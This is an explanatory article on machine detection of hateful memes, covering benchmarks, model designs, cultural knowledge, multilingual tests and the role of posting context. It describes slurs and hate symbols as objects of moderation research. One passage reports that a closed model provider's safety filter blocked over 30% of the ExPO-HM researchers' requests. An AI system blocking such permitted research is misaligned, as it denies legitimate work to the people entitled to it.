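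The leading entries in the competition built on models of this kind. According to DrivenData, more than 3,000 people took part, and the top five entries had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 and accuracies of 70 to 75%. The winner, Zhu, gave several joint-attention models extra information, including the apparent race and gender of people in the pictures, and averaged the models' predictions. Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, came third with a group of Visual BERT models. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, came fourth. They repeated the confounders and their hateful counterparts during training to increase the penalty for ignoring the picture or the words.

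Most later designs started from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, point out that these captions usually describe the picture, while the words in a meme often don't. They therefore left CLIP unchanged, added small trainable layers to adjust its output, and then multiplied the picture's features by the text's features.

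One way to combine the picture with the words is to multiply each of 1,024 picture features by each of 1,024 text features. This gives over a million products, and the resulting classifier had 1.1 billion adjustable numbers. Multiplying only the matching features gives 1,024 products, and that classifier had about 5 million adjustable numbers. The smaller classifier did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.851. *MemeTAG* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) still combines CLIP features this way, and also trains its model to predict keywords that a vision-language model has generated for the image.

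Multiplying the CLIP features of the picture and the text raised the AUROC by only 0.02. Kumar and Nandakumar got a best score of 0.838 when they instead put the features side by side in one list and passed them to a neural network. This wasn't an additive model, because a neural network can learn interactions without explicit multiplication. The equivalent design in 2020, with older picture and text encoders, had scored 0.678. Better features therefore seem to account for most of the progress between 2020 and 2022, and the method of combining them for rather little.

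Another option is a gate. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, calculate a number $g$ between 0 and 1 from both inputs and use it to mix the picture's features $h_v$ with the text's features $h_t$:

$$h = g\,h_v + (1-g)\,h_t$$

The gate averaged 0.68 on memes whose hatefulness was mainly in the picture and 0.35 on those where it was mainly in the words, so it learned which one to rely on. But the model's AUROC was only 0.66 on the 500 validation memes, where Visual BERT had scored 0.74 in 2020. One likely reason is that a gate suits memes whose picture or words are hateful on their own. Neither is in the skunk meme, so giving more weight to one doesn't help much. Guo and colleagues also used a smaller version of CLIP than Kumar and Nandakumar did, which may explain part of the gap.

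Confounders are difficult for all these designs because they look so much like the hateful memes they came from. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) tackles this directly. For each training meme, the system searches for a similar meme with the same label and a similar meme with the opposite label. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are its similarities to these two, the training penalty is

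$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

Suppose the skunk insult starts out closer to its harmless confounder ($s^- = 0.8$) than to another insult ($s^+ = 0.6$), which gives a penalty of 0.80. If training changes $s^-$ to $-0.2$ and $s^+$ to $0.8$, the penalty falls to 0.31. By reducing this penalty, the system learns to separate memes that look alike but mean different things.

### Fine-tuned vision-language models

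A vision-language model processes pictures and words together, but that alone doesn't make it good at judging memes. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, got only 63.2% right without further training, about the same as the text classifier of 2020. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, got 65.0%.

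Fine-tuning, which is extra training on labelled memes from the collection, raised the small model's accuracy to 78.6%. Mei and colleagues then froze the model and used the contrastive penalty to train a small network on top of it, which brought accuracy to 82.1% and AUROC to 0.911.

Despite the 63.2%, an untrained model may be able to connect a skunk with a remark about smell. It may interpret a meme correctly but apply a different idea of what counts as hateful. When Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model in *Learn Before You Judge*, their prompt asked whether the meme was hateful but didn't include the definition that the annotators had used. Fine-tuning teaches a model what these particular annotators counted as hateful, as well as how pictures and words interact.

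*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers wanted a model that explains a meme before judging it, since moderators need reasons. At first, explanations made the verdicts worse. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 71.9 when it answered directly and 62.3 when it explained first. The explanations often named the wrong target or the wrong kind of attack.

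So they trained the model more the way a company might train a new moderator. It first learned from a policy manual that listed the protected groups and the types of attack. It then practised identifying these in memes before practising yes-or-no verdicts. A further reward favoured confident correct answers and penalised confident mistakes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the manual raised macro-F1 from 74.5 to 75.8, the order of practice raised it to 78.4, and the confidence reward raised it to 81.1. The model had access to the picture and the words throughout, and much of the improvement came from teaching it what to look for in them.

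The highest accuracy comes from Xu and colleagues, whose model learns background knowledge about the memes before it learns to label them.

| System | Year | AUROC | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two scores | 2020 | 0.693 | 63.2% | – |
| Visual BERT | 2020 | 0.754 | 69.5% | – |
| Hate-CLIPper | 2022 | 0.855 | 76.1% | – |
| Retrieval-guided CLIP | 2023 | 0.870 | 78.8% | – |
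| Retrieval-guided Qwen2-VL-7B | 2025 | 0.911 | 82.1% | – |
| ExPO-HM | 2025 | – | – | 81.1 |
| Xu and colleagues' ProKDA | 2026 | – | 83.5% | 83.4 |
| Trained annotators | 2020 | – | 84.7% | – |

The figures for the two CLIP systems are from the comparison by Mei, Chen and colleagues. I left the competition entries out of the table because the organisers ranked them on a separate "unseen" set of 2,000 memes, while Kiela and colleagues, Kumar and Nandakumar, and Xu and colleagues used the 1,000-meme set. Macro-F1 and accuracy tend to be close when half the memes are hateful, but AUROC measures something else and is usually higher here.

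Mixing up these metrics can make a model look better than people. Kumar and Nandakumar write that Hate-CLIPper, with an AUROC of 0.858, surpasses human performance, which they give as 0.8265. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks memes, and a person who answers only yes or no doesn't rank the memes within either group. On a test set that is half hateful, the AUROC of such answers equals their accuracy. Hate-CLIPper's accuracy was 76.1% in the later comparison, well below the annotators' 84.7%.

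By 2026 that gap had almost closed. With 1,000 test memes, an accuracy of 83.5% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the test can't show whether ProKDA is worse than the trained annotators or clearly separate it from the best system of 2025. Both systems are small open models, and ExPO-HM's developers left out closed models because the provider's safety filter had blocked over 30% of their requests. The strongest current models might therefore do better, though large models without fine-tuning don't always do well at this kind of task. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 78.8% right on HarMeme, a different collection, which is about COVID-19.

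ProKDA's accuracy shows real progress on combining pictures with words. It is above the 80% that an ideal text-only classifier could reach, and far above that of any text-only classifier Kiela and colleagues built. But a stricter test of this skill than overall accuracy would measure how often a model gets a hateful meme and both of its confounders right. If the model were right 83.5% of the time on each and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 58% of the time.

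### What the collection leaves out

The way the test was built makes it useful but also unlike a social media feed. Annotators discarded memes whose images had no suitable replacement. They could replace one desert with another, but no stock photo could replace the cartoon dog in the burning room, so the collection probably contains few memes that depend on a famous template. It mainly tests whether a model can combine a generic photo with a sentence, which is only one layer of a meme's meaning.

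*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with real hateful and harmless memes from Pinterest. The Pinterest memes were more varied, and included screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background. They also had no transcripts, and OCR errors made models that use both picture and text perform worse.

The annotators of Facebook's collection also judged each meme without the post around it, so the meme about pests in the garden would count as hateful even if the person who posted it was condemning it. Some newer collections include posts, such as the set of 2,455 memes in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026).

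## What must a viewer know that the image does not show?

Facebook's collection seldom requires a viewer to recognise a particular picture, but many real memes do. *MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that uses the template "Woman Yelling at a Cat". An angry woman labelled "Anti-Maskers" shouts on the left, and a cloud-like cat labelled "God" looks down at her from the right.

A viewer who knows the template knows that the woman stands for an ignorant person who is overreacting, and so can tell that God is laughing at the anti-maskers. The viewer must also know that Covid-19 can kill to read the meme as an accusation that anti-maskers are risking their lives. Neither fact is in the image. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues list this reliance on unstated shared knowledge among the defining features of memes.

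The knowledge can be of several kinds, and one meme may need more than one of them. Apart from the cat and the potato, these examples come from *FigMemes* (Liu, Geigle and colleagues, 2022), a collection of political memes:

- Template conventions. In "Woman Yelling at a Cat", the woman is in the wrong.
- Events and people. One meme contrasts a Canadian party leader with rivals drawn as non-player characters, the scripted extras of video games. A viewer has to recognise the politicians.
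- Stereotypes. A meme in Facebook's collection puts "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" on a photo of a person. It is an attack only if the viewer connects the nonsense with a stereotype about people with intellectual disabilities.
- Coded symbols. A yellow badge in a meme about vaccination compares unvaccinated people to Jews during the Holocaust.
- Figurative language and irony. A joke about a US president's "two terms" refers to terms in office and terms in prison.

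Unlike the others, irony depends more on how a viewer uses facts than on knowing a particular fact. A viewer can recognise the president, know the term limit and still take the sentence literally.

### Testing for outside knowledge

Models did poorly on an early test of this skill. Liu and colleagues collected 5,141 memes posted on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board between 2017 and 2021 and tested whether models could identify which of six devices each meme used: allusion, exaggeration, irony, metaphor, contrast, and giving human traits to things or animal traits to people. The best model that used both picture and words had an average F1 of 46.7%, slightly below the 48.0% of a model that received only the picture. The three people who labelled each meme agreed only moderately, so some of the models' errors were debatable.

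Liu and colleagues then examined 60 mistakes by the best combined model. Nearly 60% occurred because the model missed an outside reference or failed to connect the picture, the words and their context. Mistakes about contrast usually occurred because the model had apparently learned to look for two panels side by side, as in most of the training examples of contrast.

By March 2026 models could score much higher, at least on multiple-choice questions. De Giorgis and colleagues turned the ten dimensions of M-QUEST into 609 questions about 307 memes from Facebook's collection. The dimensions are the text, the visible objects, the scene, background knowledge, emotion, intent, the target community, toxicity, analogical mapping and "semiotic projection", the part of the meme that viewers identify with. They tested eight open models. The oldest, BLIP2, got 13.2% right, worse than guessing, and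 the best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 86.4%.

The three Qwen models scored about 95% on questions that weren't about toxicity and 80 to 87% on those that were. Several of the top models had very high or perfect scores on background knowledge, and the Qwen models were weaker on intent. In one meme, a camp offers places "just for them". Two of the Qwen models took this as welcoming and missed the irony that the camp was keeping these people apart.

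The near-perfect scores on background knowledge in M-QUEST are hard to reconcile with MemeBench, where Wang, Tu and colleagues found that every model was worse at supplying background than at describing the picture. The way De Giorgis and colleagues built their test probably explains much of the difference. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the model only has to pick the relevant fact from the options. Only 35 questions were about background knowledge, and the memes came from a collection with few famous templates. A small Qwen model also drafted the questions and answers, and the researchers kept a meme only if human judges accepted its toxicity question and the proposed answer. The judges accepted both for 307 of 1,000 memes. This excluded many memes that the Qwen model had misunderstood.

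### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that gets a meme wrong may lack a fact or fail to use one it has. Nguyen and colleagues' questions partly distinguish these two problems. People wrote down the steps they had taken to work out each meme's point, and the researchers turned those steps into questions. GPT-4o scored 61.1% on identifying the relevant background facts, compared with 66.7% for people. It scored 59.6% on identifying what the meme's maker meant, compared with 97.9% for people.

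GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at picking out the background and far worse at inferring the intent. The samples are small, and the percentages correspond to 33 right answers out of 54 for GPT-4o and 36 for people on background, and to 28 and 46 out of 47 on intent. The background questions were also hard in a different way, because a correct answer had to include every relevant fact and no others. It therefore makes sense to compare the model with people on each type of question, but not to compare its two scores with each other.

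A more direct test is to give the model the missing fact and see whether the mistake goes away. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemeCULT-1K* with 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English. Thirteen models explained each meme twice, first from the image alone and then with a short note about its cultural background. An AI judge, whose scores closely tracked those of human raters, scored the explanations from nine of the models. Their average score rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5 with the note.

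Missing knowledge was therefore a large part of the problem, but many mistakes remained even with the notes. Dipto and colleagues sorted the errors of two models by cause. For Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google, gaps in cultural knowledge caused 63% of the errors on Bengali memes, and the note fixed only 22% of those. On English memes it fixed 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had fewer such gaps. On English and Hindi memes, it more often understood how the joke worked but named the wrong person or thing. Failure to see what was in the picture caused at most 2.2% of either model's errors.

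Some categories contain only a few errors, and Dipto and colleagues call the figures for single categories indicative. A short note may also have left out what the model needed. Mistakes about language were among the hardest to fix, and it is difficult to explain in a sentence why, for instance, two words sound funny together in a Bengali dialect. But if the notes contained the right facts, most of Gemma's "knowledge gaps" were also failures to use knowledge.

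### Teaching the background first

Xu and colleagues designed ProKDA, the most accurate system on Facebook's collection so far, to teach a model both the background and how to use it. They compare their method to training human annotators, who study the guidelines and background, label examples, and then review the difficult ones.

They first needed written background for each training meme, and used GPT-4o to produce it. One copy of GPT-4o received the meme, its correct label and the group it attacked, and wrote one or two Wikipedia searches. For a meme that mentions the Holocaust, the results would explain the event and its antisemitic context. Another copy used the results to write down what the words convey, what the picture conveys, and how they work together. Training then had three stages:

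1. Background. The model learned to produce this explanation from the meme, together with the label and the target.
2. Detection. The model learned to answer only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the meme is hateful.
3. Borderline cases. The model judged all the training memes again, and the researchers kept those on which it was unsure. For the larger of two models, this meant that its probability for the answer it preferred was below 0.6. They then trained it to prefer the right answer to the wrong one on these memes.

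The last stage uses a method called direct preference optimisation. Let $p_0$ be the model's probability for the right answer at the start of the stage and $p$ its probability now. With only two possible answers, the penalty simplifies to

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function that maps a classifier's sum to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model starts out slightly wrong about a meme, with $p_0 = 0.45$. The penalty starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.30 once $p$ reaches 0.70. Xu and colleagues often got worse results when they used every training meme in this stage instead of only the borderline ones.

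They also tried leaving stages out. These are the accuracies on Facebook's test set for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Background only | 68.5% | 74.7% |
| Detection only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Background, then detection | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Detection, then borderline cases | 76.2% | 80.4% |
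| All three | 80.2% | 83.5% |

Background training alone raised the larger model's accuracy by 11.3 points, but that overstates the value of background knowledge because the explanations came with the correct labels. Adding the background stage to the other two gives a fairer estimate, a gain of 3.1 points for the larger model and 4.0 for the smaller one. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training it to give verdicts.

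The model's explanations are stronger evidence that it learned something about the memes. Three students with experience labelling hateful memes rated how sound the explanations were, from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.14 to 3.51 after the background stage, and then only to 3.67 after the other two stages.

Keeping the stages separate also improved accuracy. When the 7B model learned to write the same explanations and give a verdict in a single stage, its accuracy was 72.0%, lower than with no explanations. Xu and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere with each other during training.

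ProKDA still misses some hateful memes that require only common knowledge to understand. One shows two people with intellectual disabilities making "vegetable soup" in a kitchen, with "vegetable" meant as an insult to them. That insult almost certainly appears in a language model's training data, but the model did not detect the disabilities, so it had no cue to interpret the word as an insult.

### Looking things up at decision time

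ProKDA uses Wikipedia only during training. It couldn't run the same searches on a new meme, because they depend on the correct label and the target, which a moderation tool is meant to determine. It therefore has no way to look up a politician who became famous last week, or a template whose meaning has changed since training.

The alternative is to search when the meme arrives, as a system called KAR, built by Wang, Tu and colleagues, does. The model transcribes the words, describes the picture in a short phrase and guesses who or what it shows. Software compares all this with a database of characters and other cultural references and keeps up to five close matches. For each match, it searches the web for the meme's name and origin. The model then receives the results with the image and writes its explanation.

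This fixed the model's mistake about the Chinese official with the Oscar statuette. Once the search results identified him and the story behind the scene, the model could explain the joke. Across four models, KAR raised the share of complete explanations by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. It also did better than ordinary web search with the same number of queries. Telling the models to reason step by step, without giving them new information, didn't reliably help.

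However, the models' explanations covered less of what was visible in the picture when they searched. This happened in all eight comparisons, with both KAR and ordinary search. It could be a serious problem for a moderator, because the insult may be in a small edit to a familiar image, and a web page about the original template wouldn't mention the edit.

A model must also identify the right thing to look up. According to *MemeMind* (2026), memes about games and animation require a model both to find the reference and to combine the evidence. If a model mistakes one cricketer for another, as Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done in the South Asian test, a search will return facts about the wrong man.

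The gains from the two methods aren't directly comparable, because ProKDA improves hateful-or-not verdicts on rebuilt memes, while KAR improves full explanations of memes that mostly come from online subcultures. The choice between them would depend on the meme. Training adds no searches to each decision and suits old stereotypes and symbols, which change slowly. Searching takes two calls to the model and several web queries per meme, but it can find a reference that didn't exist when the model was trained.

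### Other languages and cultures

A meme from another culture poses all these problems at once. The templates, politicians, insults and jokes may all be unfamiliar, and the text may be in a dialect rare in the training data. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages used by 98% of people online, but a model can process a language without being able to recognize what its speakers find funny.

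In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested seven general vision-language models on existing collections of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes. They compared instructions in English with instructions in the meme's own language, and no examples with one example that native speakers had chosen for each label. In a separate comparison, they put each caption through Google Translate.

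Translation made both large and small models worse, with F1 highest when the caption was in its original language. One Arabic caption, part of a couple's argument, roughly means "You made me hate girls", an exaggerated complaint that no Arabic speaker in that setting would take literally. In English it looks like a statement of hatred towards a protected group, so the model flags it. Translation can also make an attack look harmless, as when it removes the sarcasm from a Bengali meme.

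Bad translation can't be the whole explanation, because native speakers gave the German-to-English translations full marks for meaning and the Arabic-to-English ones 3.75 out of 4. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the researchers translated the separate caption but not the words inside the image, so a model could receive an English caption with an image containing Arabic text. A platform that translated both might see a smaller drop in performance, or a larger one if its OCR made mistakes.

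The effect of the prompt's language was mixed. These are the average F1 scores over the six languages:

| Model | English prompt | Native prompt | English prompt with examples | Native prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
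| CogVLM2, English version | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Wang, Ren and colleagues recommend prompts in the native language, but their results only partly support this. Without examples, a native-language prompt lowered the average score for five of the seven models. Adding examples to the native-language prompt improved all seven. Scores for single languages are less reliable than the averages, especially for German, which has only 179 memes in the whole collection.

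An average can also hide a change in the type of mistake. With an English prompt, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless Arabic memes. With an Arabic prompt, it flagged 57%, often because of a single aggressive word. Giving the model examples brought this down to 10%, but the share of hateful memes it missed rose from 7% to 36%.

Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, studied Arabic in more depth. They collected memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter, and three native speakers labelled 5,000 of them, of which 37% were hateful. The annotators agreed closely on which ones those were. The models' results on 1,000 test memes were:

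| System | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no extra training | 0.628 | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.643 | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shown five similar labelled memes | 0.708 | 45% |
| MARBERTv2, an Arabic text model, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 0.711 | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 66% |

Without extra training, every vision-language model tested missed more than half of the hateful memes. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on a few thousand Arabic examples doubled the share of hateful memes it found. MARBERTv2, a much smaller model that was not given the images, roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

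The third system in the table also looks things up at decision time, but it retrieves labelled memes instead of facts. For each new meme, it finds the training memes with the most similar pictures and text and adds them to the prompt. Adding five examples helped, but adding only one made the binary verdicts worse than adding none. This differs from the result of Wang, Ren and colleagues, whose native speakers had picked a typical example for each label. A single retrieved meme has only one label, and the model may copy it.

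### Do larger models know enough?

Larger models have learned more from the internet and know more of the background that memes rely on. On MemeBench, the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave complete explanations for 40.9%, 27.8% and 18.0% of the memes. They differed least in describing the picture, and most in naming the characters, supplying the background and explaining the joke.

The 1,253 memes in that test refer to 2,072 different characters, works and other things, and 87% of these appear in only one meme, so learning only the famous ones would not be enough. Models' knowledge of these references is also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully explained 76.7% of the English memes but only 49.9% of the Chinese ones, though the Chinese memes came from a different platform and may have been harder in other ways.

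Larger models may also be better at using the facts they receive, although Dipto and colleagues suggest that size doesn't help reliably. Their automatic scores measure how similar an explanation is to one written by a person. With the background note, the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored 66.1 on English memes and the 8-billion version scored 61.7. Human raters rated the larger version higher, at 3.64 out of 5 compared with 3.23. A model can get a high similarity score by repeating the note, so the human ratings are probably the better guide.

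Training on the task has mattered more than model size for judging whether a meme is hateful. Xu and colleagues' untrained 7B model was only 0.3 points more accurate than the 3B one. A 72B model that could collect lessons from other memes but was not fine-tuned reached 75.8%, while the 3B model reached 80.2% after all three stages of ProKDA. In the Arabic results, a fine-tuned 8B model also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

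Kmainasi and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro missed hateful Arabic memes, it had usually recognised the template and read the dialect correctly, but then described an implicit attack on a religious group or on women as humour or satire. To judge these memes correctly, the model needed a clearer standard for when a joke about a group counts as an attack on it, not more knowledge of Arabic memes. Platforms' written rules also tend to be vaguest on this point.

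## Does it matter who posts a meme, where and when?

A viewer can know a meme's template and every reference in it and still not know what a particular post of it means. Take a picture of Pepe the Frog, a green cartoon character, in a Ku Klux Klan hood. These four invented posts use the same file:

- A stranger sends it to a Jewish journalist without comment, which is harassment.
- A satirist posts it under a politician's speech about immigration. The target is the politician, whom the satirist is calling a racist.
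- The journalist reposts it with the words "This was in my replies this morning." She is documenting abuse.
- A member of a far-right group posts it after another member's slip of the tongue, and everyone there laughs. It is an in-joke, though hardly a harmless one.

A rule against hateful images would probably forbid the stranger's post and allow the satirist's and the journalist's. The in-joke is harder to judge, because it attacks nobody in the conversation but treats the Klan as a bit of fun.

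### What happened to Pepe the Frog

The cartoonist Matt Furie created Pepe the Frog for his 2005 comic *Boy's Club*, in which Pepe says "Feels good man". From 2008 people spread the character on sites such as Myspace and 4chan, and sad, smug and angry versions followed. By 2015 Pepe was one of the most popular memes on 4chan and Tumblr.

Some of the later change may have been deliberate. In 2016, an anonymous white nationalist told the Daily Beast about a campaign to take Pepe back from "normies", or ordinary internet users. "We basically mixed Pepe in with Nazi propaganda," he said, as quoted in the British magazine Prospect. He may have been exaggerating his influence. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, describes a more gradual shift. Many Pepe images from the 2016 presidential campaign merely supported Donald Trump, but offensive ones became more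 common, and people sent some of them to journalists who had criticised him.

In late September 2016 the ADL added Pepe to its database of hate symbols. Its statement, which Fortune (2016) reported, described versions of the frog with a Hitler-like moustache, a yarmulke or a Klan hood. According to the ADL, far-right activists used such images as in-jokes among themselves and to harass or shock others.

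The new meaning didn't replace the old ones. In 2019 and 2020, anti-government protesters in Hong Kong made Pepe an icon of their movement. A classifier trained on American hate speech from 2016 might have flagged the protesters' posts because they included the frog, while one trained only on memes from 2012 would have had no examples linking the frog to hate.

The ADL itself advised people to judge each use in context, since so many Pepe memes aren't bigoted. Prospect objected that if context is what counts, the list has little value. That is too quick, because a symbol can be useful evidence without settling the matter. Suppose 1 in 100 replies to a journalist is abusive, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that Pepe is 5 times as common in abusive replies as in others, and that three pairs of parentheses around a name, which antisemites used to single out Jews, are 40 times as common.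 If the two signs are independent within each group of replies, the odds that a reply with both is abusive are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5 \times 40 \approx 2$$

That is a probability of about 67%. With the frog alone it is about 5%, far too low to justify removing a post. The numbers are invented, and 67% is probably too high even on these assumptions, because the ADL notes that the two signs tended to appear together, so the second adds less evidence than the formula implies. A list of symbols can still help a platform choose which posts to review more closely, but it causes problems when a tool treats a listed symbol as enough to judge a post.

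A meme can also become unacceptable while people still use it to mean the same thing. From 2012, users of the streaming site Twitch could express excitement with PogChamp, a small picture of the streamer Ryan Gutierrez looking surprised. In January 2021, Twitch removed the picture after Gutierrez expressed support for the attack on the US Capitol. Twitch later replaced it with a picture of a Komodo dragon, and people kept using PogChamp to express excitement.

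### How quickly a meaning gets lost

Pepe's meaning changed over years, but memes about a war can lose theirs much faster because they refer to news that people may discuss for only a few days. *Born-Digital Humor and Context Saturation* (Rakityanskaya, 2025) examines this problem for archives that want to preserve memes about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

One meme, posted to Reddit on 27 February 2022, shows Russian soldiers entering Ukraine armed and represents their departure with a field of sunflowers. Two days earlier, a video had shown a Ukrainian woman telling Russian soldiers to put sunflower seeds in their pockets, so that flowers would grow where they died. The field therefore stands for dead invaders. Someone who doesn't know about the video could conclude that the meme shows soldiers bringing peace and leaving the country in bloom. Rakityanskaya cites a 2023 academic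 paper on categorizing memes about the war that interprets it this way. A moderator who did the same would mistake a meme celebrating Russian soldiers' deaths for Russian propaganda.

Rakityanskaya also asked ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, to explain memes from 2022 to 2025. She rated 50% of the explanations as adequate, 19% as partly correct and 31% as wrong. The model identified the people in the memes correctly 86% of the time and the events 61% of the time, but it identified viral words and phrases only 33% of the time. (The study gives its sample as 120 memes, although the counts add up to 130, and Rakityanskaya was the only person who rated the answers.)

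In one of the memes, a burning fighter jet falls from the sky above the caption "bi bi bi bi bi bi bi". The letters imitate a Russian vowel that the Ukrainian alphabet lacks, and the drawn-out vowel is the end of a Russian slur for Ukrainians. Ukrainians had begun to use the exaggerated cry to mock Russians who blame them for every misfortune. ChatGPT interpreted the caption as childlike sound effects. A model that recognised the slur could make a different mistake and flag the meme as an attack on Ukrainians, unless it also detected that a Ukrainian was mocking the people who use the slur.

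The average score for explanations stayed between 2.16 and 2.25 out of 3 for all four years, so these results don't show that models forget old memes. If anything, the model did worse on the newest ones, because it was less able to identify the events and people in memes from 2025, but there were only eight of those. Rakityanskaya didn't measure how fast people forget, so the claim that meanings fade quickly rests on examples such as the sunflowers. Models and people may well have opposite problems. A person who followed the war in February 2022 understood the sunflower meme at once and may need a reminder now, whereas a model can learn about the video only after people have written about it.

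### Judging a meme with and without its post

Researchers can measure how much a post matters by having models judge the same memes with and without it. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, from March 2026, does this with M3, a collection of 2,455 memes from early 2024. Of these, 1,400 come from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, 526 from X and 529 from the Chinese platform Weibo. Each meme comes with the text of its post, which averages 126 characters. The researchers labelled 1,318 memes as hateful and put each into one or more of eight categories, such as race, religion, gender and health.

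Eight models judged every meme without any extra training:

| Model | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Category macro-F1, meme only | Category macro-F1, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 67.0% | 73.4% | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 76.7% | 77.1% | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% | 86.0% | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.5% | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.2% | 74.8% | 62.0 | 58.3 |
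| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3% | 86.5% | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.5% | 59.5% | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.7% | 53.7% | 32.9 | 35.6 |

When the models were given the post as well as the meme, accuracy rose for two, fell for five and stayed the same for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which classified every meme as hateful either way. Six of the eight got worse at identifying the kind of hate. The exceptions were the two old LLaVA models, but their category scores without the post are identical, which looks like a copying error for at least one of them.

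Adding the post made both models more likely to flag memes, whether hateful or harmless. Gemini 3 found about 240 more of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 81 more of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B found about 51 more and wrongly flagged about 72 more. Accuracy therefore rose for Gemini 3, which had been missing more than half of the hateful memes, and fell slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B. A platform that considers a missed attack much worse than a wrong removal might still prefer to give Qwen3-VL-8B the post, despite the lower accuracy.

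Judging by the scores for each platform, about 232 of the 240 extra hateful memes that Gemini 3 found with the help of the post were from 4chan, where slurs are among the most frequent words in the hateful posts. Only about eight were from X and Weibo combined. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from open abuse in the post rather than from a better understanding of the meme.

The platform was also a strong clue. About 76% of the 4chan memes were labeled hateful, compared with 25% of those from X and 23% of those from Weibo. A program that ignored the memes and called everything from 4chan hateful and everything else harmless would get 76% right, more than Gemini 3 did when given the post. This partly reflects how the researchers selected memes, but it also shows why a moderation tool might judge memes by their community, and so treat every harmless joke on 4chan as hate.

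### Problems with the M3 labels

The labels are a reason for caution. Three vision-language models proposed them, and the software automatically accepted a label when the models largely agreed. People reviewed the disagreements, and three graduates then voted on what remained. One of the labelling models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also tested, so it was scored partly against its own labels. It had the highest accuracy, both with and without the post.

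The instructions to the labelling models may also explain some of the drop in category scores. The instruction for choosing between "hate" and "normal" included the post, but the instruction for naming the category mentioned only the image. If a post changed who the meme was attacking, a tested model that accounted for this could choose a different category from the label, which began as a guess from the image.

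The researchers excluded memes that stayed ambiguous after review, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases in which context should matter most. The label "hate" is also broad. One meme appears with the post "No freedom bucks for you", and the stated reason for calling it hateful is that it satirises Europe's dependence on the United States. Most people would call that political satire, and a rule against attacks on protected groups wouldn't cover it.

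In all the paper's examples where the post changes the verdict on a meme, the verdict changes from normal to hateful. Counterspeech has the opposite effect, as when the journalist's comment presents a hateful picture as evidence of abuse. M3 has no separate score for such cases.

### The same joke in two Reddit communities

M3 tests whether a post helps a model to detect hate. *MemeReaCon*, presented at a language-processing conference in 2025, tests more broadly whether models understand why someone posted a meme. It contains 1,565 posts from five Reddit communities, each with its title, any further text and the top comment.

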